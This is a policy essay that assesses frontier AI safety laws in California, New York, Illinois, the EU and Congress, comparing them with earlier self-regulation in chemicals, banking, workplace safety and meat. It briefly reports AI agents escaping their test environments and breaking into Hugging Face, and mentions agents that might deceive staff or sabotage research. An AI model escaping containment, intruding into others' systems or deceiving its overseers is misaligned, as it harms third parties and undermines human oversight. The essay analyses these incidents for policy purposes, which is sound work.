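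The Hugging Face breach was easy to understand, and it drew a far stronger reaction: a hearing, outside investigators, a pause in some of OpenAI's training and finally Bonta's lawsuit. Publicity can have a large effect when something has visibly gone wrong. The public heard about this breach because the victim noticed it. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that the other companies' silence did not mean they had had none. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

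### Whistleblowers

Employees could fill this gap, because they know whether a promised test took place. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

If an engineer who runs OpenAI's internal network noticed in June that test agents were reaching the internet, the act might not protect them, because it covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and managing networks may not count. A member of the safety team would qualify, but if the escape is not a critical safety incident and breaks no clear promise, they would have to rely on the separate protection for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The narrow definitions that excuse the company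 from reporting therefore also make employees' protection less secure.

None of the known evidence in the three disputes came from a protected whistleblower. The dispute over Codex began with OpenAI's own safety report, the one over Deep Think began with a benchmark score, and Hugging Face caught the July intruder itself. Employees may have gone to the attorney general in confidence. Some have spoken publicly, and Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff on the danger of losing control of AI. Their warning is about the direction of the whole field, so it helps explain why a state should care but does not identify a broken rule.

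### Misleading statements and other people's lawsuits

SB 53's ban on misleading statements is more promising, because a company can break it even if its framework is vague. But the exemption for good-faith statements might have protected OpenAI in February. The introduction to its Codex report said the company was "activating the associated safeguards", and a reader who stopped there would have assumed that meant all of them, but the same report noted that some were missing. That disclosure would help OpenAI show good faith, which gives other companies a good reason to disclose such doubts. It also means a company can avoid liability for misleading the public by admitting, somewhere in a long report, that it did not do what readers would expect.

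The ban might apply more easily to Google's first answer about Deep Think, if the model was in fact new. The attorney general would have to show that the spokesperson's statement was false, and that the error was material and concerned catastrophic risk.

Frameworks can also serve as evidence in suits under other laws. A person injured by a model could show a jury that the developer had called a safeguard necessary and then left it out. Voluntary policies can be used this way too, so a company that moves its strict promises out of its legal document could still have them used against it in court. Florida's attorney general is already suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, among other claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

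Such suits can penalise frankness as well as broken promises. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Much of the opening argument in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a statement in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The groups argue from these warnings that the companies know they are endangering the public and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

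If courts accept that argument, company lawyers will advise executives to give fewer warnings, and the public will learn less. A developer that promised nothing and warned of nothing would be the hardest to sue in this way, and the framework laws have the same weakness.

### What a court would need

To enforce a company's promise in court, the attorney general would have to show that the promise was part of the company's legal framework on the day the company broke it. These frameworks can change quickly. OpenAI and xAI both replaced or supplemented theirs within six months of SB 53 taking effect.

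The promise also needs a condition that somebody can check. The definition of "critical" hacking ability uses phrases such as "of all severity levels", which experts can interpret differently in good faith. xAI's limit on dishonesty, since deleted, was much easier to check, because a judge with no knowledge of AI could have seen that a score of 71.9% was over the 50% limit.

To be enforceable, a promise also has to state what happens when its condition is met. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states such consequences, but the company's legal document mostly doesn't. If a court found that a threshold in the legal document had been crossed, it might have nothing definite to order.

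Judges would also have to decide how to read unclear wording. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it. But they are reluctant to let the state penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI would rely on the second principle. The attorney general could answer that a company has little basis for claiming unfair notice of a rule it drafted itself. That seems the stronger argument, though no court has ruled on it under SB 53. If judges adopted it, companies would have a reason to write clearly and an even stronger reason to write less.

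Finally, the state needs records, especially dated test results, monitoring logs and the advice that safety staff gave before a release. A single dated document would probably settle the Deep Think question. The Hugging Face case requires much more evidence, which California has spent months trying to get. Illinois's auditors will have access to such records from 2028, and attorneys general in other states could use their published reports to work out what to request.

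## What happened when other industries' own standards became law

No court has yet ruled on a safety framework under SB 53. But governments have based laws on companies' own rules for more than half a century, and researchers have measured the effects of several of those laws.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named the general approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. A regulator that wants to stop leaks at a chemical plant can order the company to install a particular valve, or limit how much may escape. Under management-based regulation, the regulator instead orders the company to work out how leaks could happen, write a plan to prevent them and, usually, follow that plan. The company decides most of what the plan contains. The framework duties in California, New York and Illinois closely fit this description.

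Coglianese and Lazer think management-based rules make most sense when the government can't easily measure the harm it wants to prevent, and when firms differ so much, or change so quickly, that no single technical rule would suit them. Frontier AI meets both conditions. An inspector can measure smoke but not the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, and last year's best safeguard may already be obsolete. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based rules for AI for similar reasons. It compares them to a leash, which protects other people only while somebody holds it firmly.

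Coglianese and Lazer use a small model to show how requiring firms to act on what they learn can discourage them from learning it. In the model, a firm is deciding whether to study its production process. It sees a 10% chance that the study will reveal a way to save $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 to the firm, and it will go ahead if the study costs less than that. The government then announces that firms must carry out any improvements they discover. The firm also sees a 10% chance of discovering a fix that would cost it $2 million and benefit only the public. The study is now worth minus $100,000, so the firm skips it and finds neither improvement.

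A law that requires firms to act on what they find can therefore discourage them from looking. Karnofsky described a similar pressure at Anthropic, and SB 53 creates it too, because a company that finds less in its tests has to do less.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator usually has to check both a firm's planning and its follow-through. It needs access to the firm's data, the skill to judge whether the plan fits that data, and a way to tell whether the firm is carrying out the plan. If the regulator can't evaluate the planning, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that keep their own costs low and do less for the public.

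### Workplace limits that stayed in 1971

Congress wanted rules quickly when it created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), so it let the agency turn existing federal and industry consensus standards into law during its first two years without the usual lengthy process. In 1971 OSHA adopted limits on how much of several hundred chemicals a worker may breathe, typically as an average over an eight-hour shift. Most of the current limits are based on values from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private body, according to Safety+Health's *Reaching the limit on PELs*.

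This gave the whole country a legal minimum almost immediately, as supporters of SB 53 hope that law will do for AI. OSHA then tried to update the minimum. In January 1989 it reviewed 428 substances together, lowering the limits for 212 and setting limits for 164 that had none (OSHA, 1993). It left 51 limits unchanged and raised one.

In July 1992 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole update. The court required evidence, for each substance, that workers faced a significant risk and that employers could feasibly meet the new limit, but OSHA had relied on much more general reasoning. The 1971 limits, which had never had to pass that test, came back into force. In a 2014 notice that recounts this history, OSHA was still considering how it might revise them (OSHA, 2014).

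ISHN's *OSHA chemical exposure standards dangerously out of date* reported that OSHA had not updated 95% of its chemical exposure limits since 1971. OSHA now publishes newer voluntary limits next to its own, and its head advised employers who want safe workplaces to use the newer ones, according to Safety News Alert's *OSHA releases revised PEL tables with new voluntary limits*. So an employer can legally expose workers to amounts that OSHA doesn't recommend.

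This is the clearest example of lock-in. It was easy to make the private standard law but hard to replace it, because the government had the burden of proof for any change. Companies didn't need to defend the old limits.

SB 53 has far fewer numbers that could go out of date in this way, and a company can change its capability thresholds whenever it likes. But the law's structure could become hard to change, including its list of ten topics, its computing threshold, and its lack of any minimum for safeguards. The danger would be greatest in a federal version that barred states from going further, since an agency that later wanted to set minimums might have to justify each one in court.

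### Banks that estimated their own risks

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so they can absorb losses when borrowers default. Under the simplest international rule, a bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan to an ordinary company. Later rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks with approved internal models hold less capital against loans that the models rated safer. If a bank's model rated the loan half as risky, the bank needed only about €4 million and could use the rest to lend more.

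The argument for this resembled the one for safety frameworks. Supporters said that banks knew their borrowers better than any official did, and that a flat rule treated reliable and reckless borrowers alike.

Using records of individual loans in Germany, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that banks systematically reported too little risk, especially where they had the most to gain. In an earlier version of the study, the models predicted default rates that were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low (Behn and colleagues). For example, if a model predicted 20 defaults in 1,000 loans, there would actually have been 25 to 30.

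The same early version found that banks held less capital against loans made under their own models, even though those loans defaulted more often and lost more money. But the banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests their loan officers recognised the risk that the models understated. Large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones, which were less able to afford to build models.

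Supervisors had to approve a model before a bank could use it to set its capital requirement, and they could examine it afterwards. This supervision wasn't enough, because the models were complicated and the banks understood them better than the supervisors did. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) saw advantages in simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores how risky the bank thinks the assets are. The ratio is crude, but a bank can't lower its requirement by adjusting a model.

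AI developers also measure the danger of their own models, and those measurements determine which costly safeguards they need. A developer could underrate a model's abilities without lying, for instance by giving its testers less time or weaker supporting software. The banks were easier to catch because researchers could compare their forecasts with how many borrowers repaid. There is no similar count of people whom a chatbot helped to make a weapon.

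### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

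The programme specified what companies had to manage but not what they had to achieve. For example, members had to reduce waste continually, but each set its own targets. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that cutting office paper use could count. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

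King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic releases that plants must report to the federal government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size making similar products. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members.

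That result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past record. They caution against claiming that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them better. Without a comparison between members and non-members, the programme would have looked like a success, because the industry's total toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period.

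Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that the effect was hard to detect because few firms had joined or left during those years, and that the data on plants' output were poor. They tried to separate the effect of joining from the kind of firm that joins. One method used conditions at a firm's other plants, which might affect whether the firm joined but shouldn't affect pollution at the plant in question. They also found no reduction, and in several versions of the analysis members' plants polluted 7% to 9% more for their size. In the final version of the study, they estimated the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at about 16%.

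The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. If the lack of an auditor was the cause of the problem, this should have fixed it. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average (*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

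The chemical industry's experience is discouraging for Illinois's audits. Certifiers could confirm that a chemical company had a working system for managing pollution, but the company still decided how much pollution to cut. The parallel isn't exact, because Illinois can fine a developer, while the chemical association could at most expel a member.

King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It was also an industry body with its own standards, but it inspected plants and was backed by a federal regulator that could close them. The institute twice gave that regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute closely, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute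 also had few members, and they faced less competition than chemical firms because the government regulated their business. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely.

### Rules that follow the best performers

The US Clean Air Act once required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air pollutants to whatever level protected public health with an ample margin of safety. The agency could seldom determine that level, and in twenty years it set standards for only seven pollutants. AI regulators face the same problem of determining how much protection is adequate.

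In 1990 Congress listed almost 190 pollutants and told the EPA to start from what the cleanest plants were already achieving when it set limits. For each type of plant, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five if there are fewer than 30 plants in the category. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA must review its standards at least every eight years.

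These rules depend on companies' own practice as much as SB 53 does, but they require other companies to follow the practice of the best, whereas SB 53 holds each company to its own.

Gray and Shadbegian checked the results of one large application, a 1998 rule for pulp and paper mills that combined air and water standards. They followed about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009. Releases of chloroform, a by-product of bleaching pulp with chlorine, fell by almost exactly the 99% the EPA had predicted. Other toxic air pollutants fell by less than predicted, and not always significantly. So the method worked best on one substance that every mill could measure and that the cleaner mills had already found an alternative process for.

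The 12% formula would need changes before it could work for AI, because SB 53 covers only about five to eight developers, and 12% of eight is less than one company. The rule for small categories, which averages the best five, would be worse. If the industry's five developers had filters that stopped 99%, 98%, 95%, 80% and 60% of dangerous biology requests, the average would be about 86%, and the top three could weaken their filters considerably and still comply. The rule for new plants would suit AI better because developers replace their models every few months. If the law treated each model as new, every one would have to match the 99% filter.

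Japan's Top Runner programme uses a similar idea for products. Since the late 1990s the government has identified the most efficient refrigerator, air conditioner or car in each class and used it to set a target several years ahead, with some allowance for expected progress. Each manufacturer's sales must meet the target on average, so it can still sell some inefficient models if it sells enough efficient ones. After the deadline, officials can set a new target based on the model that is then most efficient. The government has enforced the targets mainly through publicity and official recommendations, with fines only as a last resort.

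Mild penalties can be enough in Japan because a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, so everyone can see which companies have failed to meet the standard. Unlike SB 53, Top Runner also rewards the leading company, because its rivals must catch up. The evidence for Top Runner is less clear than the evidence for the paper mills, since manufacturers were already improving their appliances and electricity in Japan was expensive.

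### Plans that changed what factories did

Some of the best evidence that laws can raise the floor comes from those that required little more than a plan. One of the best known is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act. Factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must trace how those chemicals move through the plant, look for ways to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify the resulting plan. The plans are confidential, and factories don't have to follow them. Even so, about 80% of factories in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified.

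Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws for toxic chemicals, which 14 states had adopted in the 1990s. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a later study of a wider group of federal and state programmes, estimated an average reduction of 11% to 15%.

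This is better evidence than the Massachusetts government's, which credited the act with part of an 87% fall in the state's toxic emissions. Coglianese and Lazer noted that many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable law.

These laws probably worked because careful planning often saved the factory money. A company that wastes less solvent, for example, also buys less of it. Massachusetts officials said they wanted factories to find reductions "that make economic sense for them". Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that when a firm would profit from improvements it hasn't looked for, the government only has to require it to look.

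Some of AI safety resembles this. A developer has strong commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its model weights, so a law that forces it to study its security may be enough to improve that security. The same goes for preventing agents from escaping their test environments, since escapes embarrass the company and can set its work back by weeks. Filters against biological misuse benefit the company much less, and in Coglianese and Lazer's model such cases demand the most from a regulator.

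The factories also had to report their toxic releases to a public federal database every year, whatever their plans contained, so neighbours and researchers could see whether a plant's pollution was falling. But the reliability of such reports depends on how well they are checked. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify what plants report.

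### Meat inspection

American meat regulation is the closest precedent for the gap between following a safety plan and having an adequate one. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify every stage at which food could become dangerous, set a limit for each (such as a cooking temperature), monitor it, and fix any failure. Plants write their own plans for doing this and don't need approval to start using them. Unlike California with AI developers, the department has inspectors on site all the time.

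In 2000 and 2001, officials reviewed the plans of 47 plants in depth, slightly under 1% of the total. They found significant violations at 44, 42 of which had not fully analysed their hazards. The regular inspectors had missed this because they could tell whether a plant was following its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review every plan in their areas.

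Yet the meat became safer. Salmonella contamination fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and cases of the main bacterial food-borne illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, warn that the figures aren't adjusted for anything else that changed in those years.

One possible reason is that the department also took its own samples and set limits for Salmonella and E. coli, so a plant with a well-written plan could still fail if its meat was contaminated. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's authority, partly because they could penalise a plant for bacteria already on the meat when it arrived. AI companies could make a similar complaint about limits on dangerous answers, since much of the underlying information comes from the public internet.

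### Privacy policies

California had already used the basic design of SB 53 in its Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which requires commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy covering certain topics and to comply with it. The act doesn't limit what the sites collect. The Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy promises as a deceptive business practice since the late 1990s.

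Privacy policies became almost universal, and regulators have won settlements from companies that broke theirs, so the law did produce disclosure and some adherence. But it also became common for policies to be long and hard to read, and to say that the company "may" collect many kinds of data and "may" share them with unnamed partners. These policies allow so much that companies seldom violate them.

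Fear of enforcement isn't the only explanation, since later laws required policies to cover more topics and companies began collecting far more data. Almost every company came under pressure at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group, and this case is weaker evidence than the studies of factories and banks. The case does match the compliance documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote.

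### Which features the AI laws have

The table compares the cases on four features that could explain the different results.

| Case | Yardstick outside the company's control | Built-in update | Inspector | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace exposure limits | Yes, set in 1971 | No | Yes | Fines | 95% of limits unchanged |
| Banks' own risk models | No | Only by the banks, with approval | Yes | Yes | Risk understated |
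| Responsible Care | No | No | None until 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the 1990s | No gain over non-members |
| Clean Air Act toxics rules | The best-performing plants | Review every eight years | Yes | Fines | Chloroform from paper mills down about 99%, other pollutants less |
| Top Runner | The most efficient product | New targets after the deadline | Product tests | Mostly publicity | More efficient products, partly for other reasons |
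| State pollution planning | None for the plan, but public data on releases | Varies | Varies | Varies | Larger falls in releases |
| Meat safety plans | Bacterial limits, partly struck down in 2001 | Plants must reassess their plans | Yes, daily | Yes | Less Salmonella, no comparison group |

Two things separate the successes from the failures more consistently than penalties and inspectors do: whether a company's performance is measured against something the company doesn't control, and whether that measure can improve over time. OSHA could inspect factories and fine them, but it could enforce only the 1971 limits. Bank supervisors had far more power over banks than California has over AI developers, and the banks still understated their risks.

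Andrew King, who tested Responsible Care, has a somewhat different list. He writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have a credible outside threat, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for making new rules. His list concerns programmes that industries run themselves, which often have no penalties. The AI laws already provide a threat, though the threat in the American law is small.

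| | Outside yardstick | Built-in update | Inspector | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | None | A state agency recommends new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York | None, though a state office can write rules | That office can revise its rules | No routine inspections | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
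| Illinois | None | None beyond the company's yearly review | A private auditor from 2028, mainly for adherence | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| European Union | State-of-the-art methods for testing and assessing risk | The duty changes as methods improve | The AI Office can test models itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

By this comparison, California's law most resembles Responsible Care plus a fine. Illinois adds the kind of check that the chemical industry adopted in 2005. New York's law could end up resembling either group, depending on whether its new office uses its rulemaking power to require comparable test results, which would at least give outsiders something to measure.

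The EU has all four features, though its yardstick for safeguards is weaker. The meat inspectors' experience suggests that the AI Office's small evaluation team will need people who can judge whether a plan is good as well as whether a company is following it.

### Where the comparison fails

In most of these cases, including chloroform, defaults and Salmonella, the harm occurs often enough to measure every year. A catastrophe that kills more than 50 people may never happen, and a decade without one would be little evidence that the safeguards were good. Chemical accident prevention is a closer match for AI in this respect, and the evidence there is weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the American regulators OSHA and the EPA began requiring accident plans only in 1992 and 1996, so much of the fall may have had other causes.

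A regulator could measure something more common than a catastrophe, such as how often skilled testers get past a model's biological filters within a fixed number of hours. This would be a rough equivalent of the Salmonella sample for AI. Companies might then train their models to pass the test, as the banks tuned their risk models to the capital rules, so officials would have to keep changing the test.

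AI also changes faster than any of these industries. A review every eight years suits paper mills, but eight years before December 2026, GPT-2 was not yet public. Fast change does make one form of lock-in less likely, because developers often have to rewrite a threshold written for one generation of models when the next arrives, though they decide whether the new threshold is stricter.

Having few AI developers makes the laws' effects harder to measure but close supervision more feasible. Bennear could compare 31,000 plants in states with and without planning laws, but no researcher will ever get a clean statistical result from a handful of companies that all come under the same laws at once. For supervision, California has fewer than ten frameworks to read, while OSHA's accident-planning rule covers more than 25,000 sites, far too many for officials to approve each plan in advance. Coglianese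 and Lazer think regulators' budgets explain why Canada requires advance approval of fish processors' safety plans and the United States doesn't.

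## Whether the first laws have led to stronger ones

Critics of SB 53 feared that legislators would pass a weak law and then resist anything stricter, so that it would stay in place as the 1971 workplace limits did. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, so by December 2026 fourteen months had passed in which that fear could have come true.

Since the first laws passed, Illinois has passed a stricter one, California's governor has asked for one, and members of Congress have drafted several. But most of these measures are still proposals, and some would require less checking than they appear to.

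The most important question is whether an outsider would check a company's adherence to its framework or the framework's adequacy. In the pathogen example, both companies would pass an audit of adherence, but the second, which set its threshold much higher, could fail a review of adequacy.

### California's laws about auditors

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. California passed two laws about auditors in 2026 but did not require any developer to hire one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises both laws.

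SB 813 lets developers ask state-approved private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess them. The state must publish its criteria for approving these bodies by 1 May 2027. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the assessment counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence and reports.

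A careful developer has some reason to use SB 813, since a good assessment could help it in court, but a careless one can ignore the law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have gone further by creating a state commission to write and publish standards.

Legislators removed the independent audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025 and still did not require audits a year later, which supports the critics. But a state can't sensibly order audits until competent auditors exist and somebody has decided what makes them independent, and these two laws begin that work. Virginia has moved more slowly. Its legislature considered licensing verification organizations but ordered a study instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

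### OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53

OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These duties would have gone further than SB 53 does now, because they would have applied whatever a company's framework promised. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach but not an agent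 that deceived OpenAI's own staff or sabotaged its research. OpenAI also didn't ask for outside checks or for any minimum standard on biological misuse.

Some people suspected that OpenAI's request for more regulation would protect it from competition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company. Kimura argued that the cost of monitoring technology, extra staff and review committees would fall hardest on smaller developers and create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules and told Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb compliance costs. The costs are real, since OpenAI said that tightening its own security had delayed its research.

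The strength of this argument depends on whom the new duty would cover. If it covered only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, like SB 53's framework duty, it would affect few start-ups. If it covered every developer above the computing threshold, like the duty to report incidents, a well-funded newcomer might have to build a monitoring system before it had any customers. But a newcomer's agents could break into other people's computers as easily as OpenAI's did. Kimura accepted that the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

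Under the strategy OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states pass compatible laws while Congress debates, and those laws eventually become the national standard. If each state goes a little further than the last, as Illinois did, that standard will be stricter than SB 53, but if "compatible" comes to mean "no stricter than California", SB 53 will have set the maximum. OpenAI has backed the stronger laws in New York and Illinois, which is some evidence for the first outcome.

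The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. Moses's mid-November survey of the state's AI safety laws lists no amendment to SB 53.

### What California's governor proposed next

On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to speed up work on the two audit laws and to recommend stronger ones. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including the "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous model.

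The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would change the law in several ways:

- The state, and not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent bodies would test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified procedures for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
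- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The proposal for baseline standards would reverse the central choice in SB 53. Under the proposal, the company with the high biological threshold could break the law even while following its own framework. Newsom blamed President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", but SB 53, which Newsom signed, also leaves the content of safety frameworks to the companies.

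Newsom leaves office in January, so others will have to pass what he has recommended. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will then work on the recommendations with the legislature (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). By early December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that Newsom thought the bills could pass within a few months and planned another order so that agencies could prepare in advance. Moses is less confident about speed. California laws normally take effect the following January, and getting one into force sooner usually requires a two-thirds vote.

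Visible failures of AI models did more to prompt California's new proposals than the company disclosures required by SB 53, though the law's supporters had expected those disclosures to show legislators which stricter rules to write. The governor's office justified the proposals by pointing to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the best-known incident.

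SB 53 may have helped by giving officials a text to amend, an emergency office already receiving reports, and a year to see what its definitions missed. It did not stop the governor who signed it from asking for something much stricter.

### When the state template nearly became a national maximum

The risk of a ceiling was greatest in Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. Bullock found that some of its transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53. Like SB 53, it required public frameworks, a yearly review and publication of material changes within 30 days. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

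The draft would also have barred states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development. This bar and the copied provisions together come close to the lock-in critics feared, in which a template that began as companies' voluntary practice becomes the most that any state may require.

But Obernolte and Trahan's draft added a good deal to the template. Every six months, licensed verification organizations would have judged whether each large developer's efforts were adequate, which no state requires. The Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for frameworks. To show why that matters, Bullock cites xAI, which published a cursory framework that California has no realistic way to improve. The draft would have raised requirements above any state's while stopping states from raising them further, and Bullock still thought this was a bad trade.

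More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the ban. According to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the sponsors responded in July by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would override only new state rules on auditing, verification, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. States could otherwise keep regulating how people use AI.

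For frontier safety, though, the July bill could have been nearly as much of a ceiling as the June draft, because it blocked new state rules on the same subjects on which California was about to propose some. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders, in a letter that ARI (2026) published, asking Congress to set a floor, let states go beyond it, and give the government, not companies, the power to set binding standards.

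Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, and calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Outright bans on state AI laws were already unpopular in July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill. In 2026, the sponsors of serious safety bills also stopped offering to override state laws in exchange for federal rules.

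The developers' own proposals are better evidence that early laws could become a ceiling. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. If Hashim is right, the bill would encourage the backsliding that Anthropic had presented SB 53 as a way to stop.

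OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law is harder to classify. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), an annotated copy of the blueprint, shows that it goes beyond SB 53 by involving outside assessors and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre. According to the notes, the check on new models would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing allowed, and OpenAI offered just one principle on the hardest question, liability for severe harm.

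### How a licensed verifier would judge a framework

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed plan for private bodies to review adequacy. King's account of the July text sets out the process:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets the requirements for verification organizations, including technical qualifications and independence from their clients, and licenses those that meet them.
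2. Each "very large" developer writes and publishes a framework and hires a licensed organization of its choice. To count as very large, a developer must have put $10 billion or more into development within three years and taken in over $5 billion.
3. The verifier gets access to the developer's operations and records. It judges whether the framework, the safeguards and the company's governance reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
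4. Every six months the verifier sends its assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't bury a bad one.
5. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend its development or release.

Developers in the next tier down, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending, are audited only for adherence, by an auditor who needs no licence. In the July version, breaking the act's transparency and reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A month-long breach could cost up to $30 million. By contrast, SB 53 does not make clear whether each day of a breach counts as a separate violation.

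If both companies in the pathogen example were very large, the verifier would have to assess whether the second company's threshold is low enough, and could report to the government that it isn't. If the second company were in the lower tier, its auditor would only confirm that it follows its framework. King defends this as a sensible use of effort, because checking compliance takes much less time than judging whether a framework is adequate. However, the developers with the weakest safeguards are not always the richest, so a law meant to raise the floor could subject stronger frameworks to closer review than weaker ones.

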